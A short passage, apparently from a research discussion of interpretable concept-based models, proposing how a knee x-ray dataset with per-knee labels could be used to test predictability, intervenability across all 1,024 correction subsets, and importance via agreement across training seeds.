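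The knee x-rays would suit a fuller test on real images, because each knee has its own labels. Researchers could test predictability by shortening the concept list in steps, and intervenability by checking all 1,024 subsets of corrections. For importance, they could measure only how well models trained from different seeds agree, since nobody knows exactly how much each bone spur counts toward a radiologist's grade.
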